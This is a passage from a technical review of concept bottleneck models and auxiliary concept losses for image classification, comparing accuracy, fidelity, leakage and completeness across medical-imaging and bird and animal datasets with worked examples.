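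*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) is the cleanest comparison of architectures but the least informative about accuracy. Narayanan added outputs for spiculation and lobulation to a small 3D network for lung nodules, which increased its parameters from 69,729 to 69,859. AUROC for malignancy was 0.558 with the concept outputs and 0.552 without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.090. But both models were barely better than chance at rating malignancy, and the concept outputs were no better, with AUROCs of 0.546 and 0.480. Because the network learned little about the concepts, the concept loss was unlikely to help it rate malignancy.

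The best model in *A Hybrid CNN-VSSM model for Multi-View, Multi-Task Mammography Analysis* (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.9967 when it predicted both the BI-RADS score and the diagnosis. Its AUROC was almost the same when it predicted the diagnosis alone, so there was little room for improvement.

Two other studies report clearer gains, although neither tests a plain concept branch. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about chest x-rays in text. Its extra outputs predict whether the x-ray is abnormal, whether tubes are misplaced, and where findings are. Its generated answers were better than those of an otherwise identical model trained without these outputs, both on all eight measures of locating findings and on classifying abnormality. The extra outputs are closer to the final tasks than a list of named concepts would be.

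In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified brain tumours with a model that mixes the two designs. The model scores each concept between 0 and 1 and uses the score to blend two learned vectors, one for presence and one for absence. It then adds a residual term computed directly from the features, so information can reach the label without passing through the score. With 50 training cases, the macro F1-score was 66.70%, compared with 56.41% for baselines without concepts. On the full cohorts, Wang and colleagues describe their accuracy only as competitive with unconstrained models. The concept labels seem to have helped most when task labels were scarce.

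### A branch tied to the prediction

None of these branches has to agree with the diagnosis beside it. A network could list a smooth, well-defined margin and still call the mass malignant. Sarkar and colleagues' framework tries to prevent such mismatches with the second classifier described in the first section, which predicts the label from the concepts alone. The fidelity loss is the term that ties its predictions to the main classifier's. The backbone is a ResNet-18, and both the concept encoder (the layer that computes the concept values) and the second classifier are single layers. Two more losses shape the concept values:

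- *Reconstruction loss.* A decoder tries to redraw the image from the concept values alone, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original. This pushes the concept values to retain what is in the image.
- *Concept loss.* If the dataset has concept labels, this optional loss pulls each concept value towards its label.

The decoder is only needed for training. With it, the framework takes 6.9 seconds per pass through a small image dataset, compared with 4.2 for a bottleneck, but prediction takes about the same time for both.

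Sarkar and colleagues tested the framework on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, and on birds with all 312 attributes. The first three rows below show the accuracy of each model's main prediction. The last two rows are for the second classifier, which uses only the concepts.

| | AwA2 | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 81.61% | 64.17% |
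| Framework without concept labels | 81.04% | 63.05% |
| Framework with concept labels | 85.70% | 65.28% |
| Second classifier, with concept labels | 83.30% | 62.59% |
| Agreement between the two classifiers, with concept labels | 97.19% | 95.87% |

The concept labels added 4.7 points on the animals and 2.2 on the birds. The gain on the animals is large for a change to the loss function. Replacing ResNet-18 with the stronger DenseNet-121 raised accuracy by only one further point, to 86.73%.

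These figures can't show how much accuracy the framework loses, because Sarkar and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a plain ResNet-18. They write that the framework is competitive with standard classifiers, but they compare it with the bottleneck and with a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts without labels. The version without concept labels isn't a prediction-only baseline either, since it still has the concept encoder, the decoder and the fidelity loss. The bird accuracies are far below Koh and colleagues', probably partly because the bird dataset is smaller. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 2010 release of it.

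Their ablations also leave the main question open. They removed the decoder on only one dataset, CIFAR-10, and report a slight rise in accuracy without giving a figure. They did not remove the fidelity loss, so its effects on accuracy and agreement are unknown.

Another experiment replaced the concept labels with a task that needs no annotation, predicting how far an image has been rotated. *Inducing Semantic Grouping of Latent Concepts for Explanations* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, introduced the idea. In the later framework, the rotation task lowered accuracy by about a point on both datasets compared with using no extra task. So an additional loss on the concept values does not always help, and the gains from concept labels presumably depend on what the labels describe.

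### Does the branch explain the prediction?

An auxiliary branch can describe an image correctly without influencing the prediction. Suppose every gull in the training photographs has water behind it. The main classifier may learn to predict "gull" from the water, while the concept branch correctly outputs grey wings and a yellow beak. A user would assume the wings and beak were the reasons for the prediction. But in a new photograph of a gull in a car park, the main prediction may change while the concepts stay the same and remain accurate.

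The accuracy gains show that the concept loss changed the features during training in a way that helped the network predict the label, but they don't show that the network used the "grey wings" part of those features to label a particular photograph.

A fidelity loss guards against one kind of failure, in which the listed concepts support a different answer from the one the model gives. In Sarkar and colleagues' results, the two classifiers disagree on about 4% of photographs, and a user could treat the explanation as unreliable in those cases. The classifiers also share many mistakes. They agree on 95.87% of photographs, but the second classifier is right on only 62.59%, so both give the same wrong species on at least 33%. With 200 species to choose from, this can't be coincidence. The second classifier has learned to follow the first even when the first is wrong.

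But in the gull example the two classifiers also agree on every training photograph, so the fidelity loss would be zero even if they reached those answers in different ways.

The concepts don't even need to mean anything for agreement to be high. Without concept labels, agreement on the birds was 97.52%, slightly higher than with them. The architecture may explain why. Unless there is a non-linear step between the concept encoder and the second classifier, they combine into one linear map, as in the linear bottlenecks that Tapli and colleagues tested with random strings. The main classifier of a ResNet-18 is normally such a map too. If there are at least as many concepts as classes, the second classifier can copy the first exactly, whatever the concept values stand for. The agreement rates without concept labels fit this account:

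| Dataset | Concepts | Classes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 99.11% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 50 | 97.84% |
| Birds | 312 | 200 | 97.52% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 1,000 | 90.22% |

ImageNet is the only one of the four tasks with fewer concepts than classes, and it has the lowest agreement. This suggests that having too few concepts may reduce agreement, but ImageNet is also the hardest task, which could explain the result instead.

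In an intervention test, Sarkar and colleagues also set the strongest concepts for each image to zero and predicted the label again. Accuracy on the birds fell from 62.59% to 32.59%, which shows that the second classifier depends on the concepts. The main classifier doesn't take the concept values as input, so the intervention would not have changed its predictions.

Shimaya ran a more direct test of whether concepts influence a diagnosis. In one version of the mammogram network, the part that rates malignancy received the predicted concept along with the image features. Shimaya replaced the predicted values with the true ones and recomputed the diagnosis. Average precision did not change for shape and margin, and it fell from 61.2 to 61.1 for distortion. Only the assessment score made a real difference, raising average precision from 61.6 to 68.9. The network apparently relied almost entirely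 on the image features, even though it also received the concepts.

Shimaya's own method changes those features instead. Let f be the features for a suspected mass and L the concept loss between the network's predicted margin and the radiologist's correction. The method computes the gradient of L with respect to f, which gives the direction in which a small change to the features would increase the error most. It then takes a step the opposite way,

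f_new = f − α × ∇L

and recomputes the diagnosis from f_new. The network's weights stay fixed, and validation data determine the step size α. If the diagnosis doesn't depend on the features that the margin output reads, this step should have little effect on it.

In the simpler network, where the concept is only an auxiliary output, correcting the margin raised average precision from 63.2 to 64.7. Correcting the distortion raised it from 62.3 to 62.5, and correcting the shape did not help. The five lung CT concepts gave gains of 0.5 to 1.5 points. Random corrections did not help the mammogram models, so the gains depended on the content of the correction. Among the networks with a single extra output, correcting the assessment score again gave the largest improvement, from 62.4 to 69.8, but a radiologist who corrects that score is nearly supplying the answer. In the network that predicts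 margin, distortion and assessment together, correcting all three raised average precision from 64.6 to 73.4.

These results are evidence that the diagnosis and some of the concepts share features, which a fidelity score cannot establish. The overlap looks modest for the visual findings. The method can also create combinations of features that no real image would produce, and Shimaya shows a case where a correct but suspicious-looking finding raised the malignancy score of a benign mass.

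### Making the label depend on the concepts again

The more direct remedy is to remove the path that bypasses the concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) does this with a wrapper that turns a frozen backbone's features into one vector per concept and predicts the label from those vectors alone. Setting a concept's vector to zero removes its contribution to the prediction. By construction, the concepts therefore cause the wrapper's output, though not the original network's. Each vector's length represents whether the concept is present, but its direction can carry other details, so the named concept may not fully explain the prediction.

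*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a "bottleneck mode" for models with a path that bypasses the concepts. The more a model relies on that path, the more accurate but less interpretable it becomes. In bottleneck mode, the prediction depends only on the concepts. Sarkar and colleagues' second classifier already provides something close to this. It is less accurate than the main classifier, by 2.4 points on the animals and 2.7 on the birds, and on the birds it is also less accurate than the ordinary bottleneck.

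*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) introduces coop-CBM, a model whose auxiliary branch predicts the label instead of the concepts. The auxiliary label output and the concept outputs share every layer except the last, so the auxiliary label loss can shape the shared features without passing through the concepts. The final prediction comes only from the concepts, so a user can intervene on them as in any concept bottleneck model.

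They also added a concept orthogonality loss. It compares pairs of images in a training batch by the cosine similarity of their shared features, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each concept, d₁ measures the similarity of pairs with the same label for that concept, and d₂ that of pairs with different labels. The loss is

(1 − d₁) + w × |d₂|

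where w sets the balance between the two terms. Minimising it pulls matching images together and pushes the others towards right angles. The table shows task accuracy on birds, on animals and on TIL, a dataset of tumour tissue.

| Model | Birds | AwA2 | TIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only baseline | 82.3% | 96.2% | 51.1% |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 95.4% | 49.6% |
| coop-CBM | 83.6% | 96.6% | 53.4% |
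| coop-CBM with orthogonality loss | 84.1% | 97.0% | 54.2% |

The full model beat the baseline on all three datasets, by 1.8, 0.8 and 3.1 points. The orthogonality loss also raised coop-CBM's concept accuracy on the birds from 93.9% to 97.3%. Part of the loss's benefit may have little to do with separating concepts, because it compares the same feature vectors for every concept. If the bird labels are class-level, two photographs of one species match on every concept, so the loss also clusters their feature vectors by species.

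The baseline wasn't trained on concept labels, so a fairer comparison would include a multitask model that was. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou don't report one. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the auxiliary branch beat its baseline on the birds by 1.3 points, the same margin as coop-CBM without the orthogonality loss. Most of the gain may therefore come from training shared features on both targets. If so, coop-CBM's contribution is to keep that gain while making the final prediction through the concepts.

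Whether the predictions depend on the named concepts is less certain. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou checked for leakage by rounding the concept scores to yes or no. Rounding only at test time lowered bird accuracy from 83.6% to 83.0%. Rounding during training lowered it to 82.1%, just below the baseline, although the version with the orthogonality loss still reached 83.2%. They conclude that the model does not necessarily depend on leakage. But coop-CBM without the orthogonality loss predicted concepts less accurately than their independent bottleneck (93.9% against 96.6%) and still identified more birds correctly (83.6% against 76.0%). This may be because its concept mistakes follow a pattern that helps identify the species, and rounding would not remove that pattern.

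## Why can a concept loss leave accuracy unharmed, or raise it?

A concept loss gives the network extra information during training, which reduces errors caused by limited data. It also restricts which networks training can reach, and may rule out the most accurate one. How much this restriction lowers accuracy depends mainly on whether the labelled concepts contain the information the task needs, which the next section covers.

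Wang and colleagues express this trade-off as an inequality that holds for any architecture. Consider only the predictors whose weighted concept loss is at most some limit τ, and suppose training finds the one with the lowest task loss on n examples. With high probability,

expected task loss ≤ lowest expected task loss within the limit + 4 × complexity + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

Rademacher complexity measures how well the allowed predictors could fit random noise. A stricter limit leaves fewer predictors, so the complexity falls or stays the same, while the lowest achievable task loss rises or stays the same. The concept loss improves the bound if the complexity term falls by more than the lowest loss rises. Bounds like this are usually loose for deep networks, so the inequality describes the trade-off but doesn't predict which change will be larger.

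### A case simple enough to calculate

In linear regression, the benefit of concept labels has a formula. Koh and colleagues compared an independent bottleneck with a prediction-only model in this setting:

- The input X is a list of d numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ_X².
- The k concepts are C = XB + ε₁, where B is a d × k matrix of weights and the noise in each concept has variance σ_C².
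- The label is Y = Cb + ε₂, where b is a list of k weights and the noise has variance σ_Y².

So σ_C² is the variance in a concept that the input doesn't explain, and σ_Y² is the variance in the label that the concepts don't explain. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues also require the columns of B to be perpendicular and, like b, to have length one.

The prediction-only model estimates the d weights from X to Y directly. The bottleneck estimates B with one regression and b with another, then multiplies the results. Even a model that knew all the true weights would have a mean squared error of σ_C² + σ_Y², so the useful comparison is between the excess errors above that floor. For a large number of examples n, these are approximately:

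- prediction-only model: (d/n) × (σ_C² + σ_Y²)
- bottleneck: (d/n) × σ_C² + (k/n) × σ_Y² × σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_C²)

The prediction-only model has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck encounters the label noise only when it estimates the k weights from concepts to label. The last fraction is at most 1, so leaving it out and dividing gives the bound:

bottleneck's excess error / prediction-only excess error ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

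Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, so k/d = 0.01, and σ_Y² = 1. If the concepts have little noise (σ_C² = 0.1), the bound is 0.11/1.1, or 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the other model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label (σ_C² = 1), the bound is 1.01/2, or about 0.51.

The ratio stays the same as the data grow, but the absolute benefit shrinks. With σ_C² = 0.1 and σ_X² = 1, Koh and colleagues' finite-sample formulas give total errors of 1.222 for the prediction-only model and 1.112 for the bottleneck at 10,000 examples, a 9% reduction. At 100,000 examples, the errors are 1.111 and 1.101, a reduction of under 1%.

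In this setting, the bottleneck can't do worse than a model without one, because the bound never exceeds 1 when there are no more concepts than inputs. This assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so the bottleneck excludes no useful information. It also assumes that the relationships are linear and that the label noise is independent of the concept noise.

A less obvious assumption is that Y is computed from the noisy C, so errors in the recorded concepts carry over to the label. The knee data probably violate this, because a single radiologist recorded most of the concepts, while two graded the severity and a third helped settle certain disagreements. An error in a concept label therefore may not have affected the grade.

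The bound also covers only independent training, whose results on the knee data varied too much between runs to establish a gain. It does not explain the clearer improvements from sequential and joint training.

### Does the benefit fade with more data?

Wang and colleagues tested this on brain tumours by training on five random subsets of each size. The table gives average macro F1-scores.

| Training cases | With concept supervision | Without |
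|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.70% | 56.41% |
| 100 | 80.02% | 77.32% |
| 150 | 84.58% | 72.70% |

With all 164 cases, the gap narrowed, and a variant supervised only on biomarker concepts scored highest, at 81.68%. The benefit did not fade steadily as cases were added, though. The gap was larger at 150 cases than at 50, and the baseline did worse with 150 cases than with 100. At 50 cases, the standard deviations across subsets were 11.7 points with concepts and 22.0 without, so the 10-point gap is only about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent.

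The inputs differed too, because only the baseline received the text of the pathology reports. But a language model had extracted the concept labels from those reports, so the concept model learned from them indirectly. The results are compatible with the theory but weak evidence for it. Koh and colleagues' knee bottleneck matched its baseline with about a quarter of the x-rays, which is better evidence that concept labels can make up for having fewer images.

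### Counting what a hidden layer has to learn

*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) studies joint training in the linear network from the first section, which maps an input x to a hidden layer Bx and then to a prediction ABx.

The analysis assumes Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of all possible weight settings and gives more influence to settings that fit the data. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. When the number of training examples n is large, the expected error is approximately a constant divided by n. A model with a smaller constant, called the learning coefficient, needs less data to reach a given error.

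In an ordinary regression, the learning coefficient is half the number of weights. A linear network without concept labels can have a smaller coefficient, because many weight settings make identical predictions. Suppose the correct label is 2c₁ + c₂. One network can compute it from hidden units c₁ and c₂, with output weights 2 and 1. Another can compute it from hidden units c₁ + c₂ and c₁, with output weights 1 and 1. If the hidden units must also match concept labels for c₁ and c₂, only the first network fits.

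Hayashi and Sawada proved that labelling every hidden unit removes this freedom, so the coefficient returns to half the number of weights, which is H(M+N)/2 for N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs.

In a partial concept bottleneck, the unsupervised units don't have to match any concepts. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, also by Hayashi and Sawada, bounds the coefficient by the sum of two parts. The H₂ labelled units contribute H₂(M+N)/2. The H₁ unsupervised units contribute the coefficient of an ordinary linear network of that size, which depends on its true rank r, the number of independent directions required of those units. When M + H₁ is less than N + r, this second part is (H₁M + r(N − H₁))/2.

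Take 100 inputs, 10 outputs and 20 hidden units. With every unit labelled, the coefficient is 20 × 110/2 = 1,100. Now leave ten units unsupervised, with a true rank of 2:

- labelled units: 10 × 110/2 = 550
- unsupervised units: (10 × 10 + 2 × 90)/2 = 140

The total is at most 690. With 10,000 examples, the expected error would be about 0.110 for the full bottleneck and at most about 0.069 for the partial one. Most of this reduction comes from the low rank. If the unsupervised units needed all ten directions, the bound on the total would be 1,050.

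Another reason the comparison favours the partial bottleneck is that the error counts concept predictions as well as label predictions. The full bottleneck has to predict 20 concepts and the partial one only ten, a difference Hayashi and Sawada note. Some of the drop in error from 1,100 to 690 may come from predicting fewer concepts, so it doesn't establish that the partial model predicts labels better.

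The same problem affects comparisons with a prediction-only network. Such a network with 20 hidden units and the same inputs and outputs has a coefficient of at most 500. That is less than half the full bottleneck's, but it includes no concept errors. We therefore can't tell from the theorems whether concept supervision raises or lowers task accuracy.

They do allow a fairer comparison between a full bottleneck and an auxiliary branch, because both predict the same labels and concepts. Hayashi and Sawada call the auxiliary design "multitask" and prove that it behaves like an ordinary linear network with the concepts as additional outputs. In the example with 20 labelled concepts, a 20-unit multitask network also has a coefficient of 1,100, provided that no concept can be calculated from the others. With 30 hidden units, the coefficient rises to 1,150.

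Overlap between concepts helps the multitask network more than the bottleneck. If 12 independent directions are enough to produce all 20 concepts and ten outputs, the 20-unit multitask network's coefficient falls to 780, because its hidden units can serve several concepts. The proof for the bottleneck implicitly assumes that concepts don't overlap. Allowing for overlap lowers the bottleneck's coefficient only from 1,100 to 1,060, because the bottleneck still has to learn a separate unit for each concept.

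These theorems cover models that differ from the image classifiers in the earlier sections. Those classifiers are deep and mostly non-linear, and gradient descent finds one weight setting instead of averaging over many. The theorems also assume that the network can represent the true relationship exactly, so they don't account for any harm from missing concepts. Hayashi and Sawada suggest applying the theorems to the last layers of a network on top of a frozen backbone, which is probably the closest practical case. Neither paper tests the predictions numerically.

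### Many networks can be almost equally accurate

The two networks that compute 2c₁ + c₂ are a small example of the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for the observation that many datasets have many different models with about the same lowest error (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). The models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's form the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it may include a network whose hidden units match the named concepts. A concept loss can then steer training towards that network with little drop in accuracy.

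*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to motivate its design. It fixes a library of concepts before training and requires every model to build its output from those concepts. This narrows the set of possible models in advance, whereas explaining a finished network describes only the model that one training run happened to produce.

Much of the evidence for the Rashomon effect comes from simpler models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* argues that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that earlier methods for computing Rashomon sets were limited to yes-or-no classification of tabular data, and introduces what it calls the first method for images.

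Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for such variety among concept bottlenecks. They trained ten models together on one frozen backbone, giving each its own small set of trainable adjustments. Their loss combined three terms:

- the largest task loss among the ten models;
- the largest concept loss among the ten models;
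- a penalty for similar concept scores across models.

Feng and colleagues counted a model as near-optimal if its combined task and concept error on validation data was within 0.03 of a reference bottleneck's, which allows a difference of roughly 1.5 percentage points in each kind of accuracy. All ten models met this standard on the bird and animal datasets, yet they relied on different concepts. When the researchers combined the lists of each model's ten most influential concepts, the result had 59 entries for the animals and 63 for the birds, compared with the ten it would have had if every model had used the same concepts.

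To recognise a beaver, for example, one model relied mostly on the absence of traits such as stripes and flying. Another gave more weight to traits that were present, such as being small and having chewing teeth.

This is good evidence that concept labels leave a network considerable freedom. But the reference model was itself a concept bottleneck, so the experiment doesn't show that any of these models matched an unrestricted network. How easily a search found alternatives on the birds also depended on the method. Feng and colleagues compared theirs with three others. Training separate bottlenecks from different random starting points produced bird models within the tolerance, with 51 concepts on their combined list. Randomly switching off units and training several final layers on shared concepts both produced none.

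The Rashomon argument therefore explains how a concept loss could be harmless, but we can't use it to predict whether one will be harmless for a particular task. The slight accuracy gain on the knee task fits the argument. The convolutional network's drop in accuracy on lung nodules suggests that the most accurate networks for that task didn't satisfy the constraint, or that training failed to find one that did.

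### When the two losses pull in the same direction

Whether training finds a suitable network depends partly on the gradients of the two losses. A gradient lists how quickly a loss would rise as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. In joint training, the gradient for the shared weights is the task gradient plus λ times the concept gradient. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart.

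The table gives a close approximation of how one training step would change the task loss in a hypothetical network with two shared weights, a task gradient of (3, 1) and a step size of 0.01.

| Concept gradient | Loss weight λ | Cosine similarity | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | −0.10 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| (−2, 1) | 1 | −0.71 | −0.05 |
| (−2, 1) | 3 | −0.71 | +0.05 |

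The concept loss speeds up learning of the task when its gradient agrees with the gradient of the task loss. If the two gradients conflict, the concept loss slows that learning, and with a large enough weight on the concept loss, the update increases the task loss.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* proposes removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In the third row, this changes the task gradient to (1, 2) and the concept gradient to (−0.5, 1.5). The combined step still lowers the task loss by 0.05, and it also lowers the concept loss by 0.025, which the original step left unchanged.

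The correction isn't always this helpful. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the method relies on applying its corrections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may sometimes be a mistake. The method also gives no direct control over the final compromise between the losses, which is a drawback for developers of concept models, who may want to decide how much task accuracy to give up.

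Agreement alone doesn't guarantee faster learning either. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the shape of the task loss, adding an auxiliary gradient gives a better guaranteed rate of progress if

ρ > βη(B − 1)/2

ρ is the component of the auxiliary gradient along the task gradient, divided by the task gradient's length. B is an upper bound on the ratio of the combined gradient's squared length to the task gradient's squared length. η is the step size, and β limits how quickly the task gradient changes as the weights move. For the agreeing gradients in the table, ρ is 0.5 and B is 2.5, so the condition holds if βη is below about 0.67. With larger steps, the longer combined gradient could overshoot.

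In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models with concept supervision reached a low training loss earlier than the baseline. That fits the result, but the researchers didn't measure the angle between the gradients. Their auxiliary loss also included a term unrelated to concepts, and learning faster doesn't necessarily mean ending with a more accurate model.

The literature of 2025 and 2026 seems to contain no direct measurements of task and concept gradients in concept models. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closest, by examining how wrong concept labels distort the concept gradient. The researchers trained a bottleneck on concepts alone for 100 steps, with noise levels of 10% and 30%. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss deviated further from its noise-free direction than that of their proposed loss, especially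 early in training and at the higher noise level. The experiment had no task loss, so it can't show whether task and concepts conflict, but it raises the possibility that some conflicts come from labelling mistakes and would disappear with better labels.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adjusts the size of the concept loss without measuring the direction of its gradient. It multiplies the chosen loss weight by the running average of the task loss and divides it by that of the concept loss, which keeps the two terms on a similar scale throughout training. With the knee model's final losses, about 0.17 for the task and 2.9 for the concepts, this would reduce a loss weight of 1 to about 0.06. That would stop the concept loss from dominating, but the two gradients could still point in opposite directions.

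Changing the weight on the concept loss gives indirect evidence of whether it conflicts with the task loss. Wang and colleagues report that too large a concept weight severely harmed their model, which had a macro F1-score of 73.48%. But a strict bottleneck without the increased weight scored 73.64%, so the weight itself may have made almost no difference. Koh and colleagues' comparison of several loss weights is more informative. They found almost no trade-off on the knee dataset, which suggests little lasting conflict, but a visible one on the bird dataset, which suggests that the two losses competed there.

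## What happens when the labelled concepts do not determine the answer?

A concept set is complete if the true concept values determine the task label. If they don't, a bottleneck that carries no information beyond those values can't reach full accuracy, even if it predicts every concept correctly.

Suppose a dataset has 200 equally common species, and 20 pairs of species have identical concept vectors. A model that recognises every concept perfectly can identify the 160 species whose vectors are unique. For the other 40 it has to guess between two species, so it is right half the time. Its accuracy is at most (160 + 20)/200 = 90%.

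There are two common ways to score completeness. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, compare accuracies:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If the full model in the example is always right, this gives (0.90 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005), or about 0.90. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead divides the information that the concepts carry about the label by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. The concepts leave one bit of doubt for a fifth of the birds, which is 0.2 bits on average, so the score is 7.44/7.64, or 0.97. A concept set can therefore carry 97% of the information about the label and still limit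 accuracy to 90%.

A single missing concept can matter far more than this. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, every concept is an independent coin flip, and the label indicates whether an odd number of them are present. If any one concept is missing, the others predict the label no better than chance, and completeness drops from 1 to 0.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed most of the concepts from the bird and animal datasets. The table gives task accuracy before and after. The "hard" bottleneck passes only yes-or-no concept values to its final layer, which limits leakage.

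| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only baseline | 68.60% | 64.77% | 92.93% | 92.50% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.91% | 100% | 76.20% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.63% | 47.87% | 92.30% | 68.20% |

For the animals, most of the accuracy loss occurs because the nine concepts don't separate all 50 kinds. Even with the true concept values, accuracy has a ceiling of 76.20%.

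For the birds, however, the true values of the 22 concepts would identify far more birds than the baseline does, yet the bottleneck's accuracy still falls by about 22 points. This is probably because the full list of 112 attributes is highly redundant. A model can get several of the 112 wrong and still be closest to the right species, but with only 22, one mistake may be enough to point to another species. So removing concepts can lower accuracy even when the remaining ones contain enough information to beat the baseline.

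The baseline doesn't use concept labels, but its accuracy also differs by nearly four points between the two versions of the bird task. Gaps of that size between models in this experiment may therefore come from the set-up.

Leakage lets a bottleneck exceed the accuracy ceiling, because small differences in the concept scores can separate two species with identical concept labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) found that bottlenecks that limit such leakage lost more accuracy as the number of bird concepts shrank. Most proposed remedies represent the missing information separately, so that the concept scores don't have to encode it.

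### Extra units without labels

Sawada and Nakamura's partial concept bottleneck, CBM-AUC, borrows its unsupervised units from the self-explaining neural network. The score for a label is a weighted sum over all units, labelled and unsupervised:

f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θₙ(x)cₙ(x)

A small network computes the weights θ from the image's features, so the same concept can count for more in one photograph than in another. Training minimises

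task loss + α × discriminator loss + β × stability loss + λ × concept losses

The first and last terms are the same as in an ordinary joint bottleneck. The other two come from the self-explaining network, in modified form:

- *Discriminator loss.* A second small network receives a set of unit values together with a set of backbone features, and learns to output 1 if both came from the same image and 0 if they didn't. It can succeed only if the unit values retain information about the image. The original self-explaining network used a decoder that redrew the whole image, and Sawada and Nakamura couldn't run that version on photographs of this size.
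- *Stability loss.* This penalises the difference between the prediction's actual gradient and the gradient it would have if the weights θ were constant. A low value means that the model behaves almost like a linear one for images similar to the current one, so a user can read the weights as the importance of each unit.

For each bird image, the model also sets the smallest half of the unsupervised values to zero. The table compares error rates and gives two standard deviations across starting points. The baseline figure comes from Koh and colleagues.

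| Model | Labelled units | Unsupervised units | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 112 | 0 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Modified self-explaining network | 0 | 256 | 19.1% ± 0.3 |
| CBM-AUC, 128 units | 112 | 16 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| CBM-AUC, 256 units | 112 | 144 | 17.7% ± 0.9 |
| Prediction-only baseline | 0 | – | 17.5% ± 0.8 |

The larger CBM-AUC closes all but 0.2 points of the gap to the baseline, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. Its concept error is also slightly lower than the bottleneck's (0.028 against 0.031). This fits the explanation of leakage that Sinha and Zhang attribute to Sawada and Nakamura, in which a layer that is too narrow forces other information into the labelled units.

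The 112 attributes already distinguish all 200 species, so incompleteness can't explain the improvement. The extra units probably compensate for mistakes in the predicted attributes. Just 16 of these units account for 1.6 of the 2.2 points gained. But CBM-AUC, unlike the ordinary bottleneck, also has weights that depend on the image, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra units.

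Sawada and Nakamura then tested smaller sets of labelled concepts. They removed concepts at random and added an unsupervised unit for each one removed, keeping the total at 112. CBM-AUC's task error changed only slightly as more labelled concepts were removed, while the ordinary bottleneck's error rose sharply.

They also checked whether the new units matched the missing concepts. For each original attribute, they found the unit that correlated with it best, then averaged the squared correlations. This average fell about as much for CBM-AUC as for the bottleneck. The unsupervised units evidently carried information that helped identify the species, but not in the form of the attributes people named.

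Their second dataset, BDD-OIA, consists of driving videos, each with labels for four actions (going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and 21 concepts, such as "traffic light is green". More than one action can be correct. The model used the last frame of each video. It had an object detector as its backbone and nine unsupervised units.

| Model | Actions (mean F1) | Concepts (mean F1) |
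|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.610 | 0.292 |
| Modified self-explaining network | 0.539 | 0.098 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.658 | 0.342 |

Nearly all of the improvement in predicting actions came from the two turns, whose F1-scores rose by 0.07 and 0.09, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for going forward and stopping. Perhaps the 21 concepts describe the reasons for turning less fully than the reasons for the other actions. There is no prediction-only baseline here, but an earlier multitask model that predicted actions and concepts side by side scored higher on actions (0.718) and lower on concepts (0.208). That model also used features of individual objects, so the comparison isn't well matched. Changing the backbone from the object detector to Inception-v3 lowered CBM-AUC's action score from 0.658 to 0.485, a larger effect than adding the unsupervised units had.

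Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a unit, show what some of the unsupervised units respond to. One unit responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead all at once, which makes it hard to name.

### Two vectors for each concept

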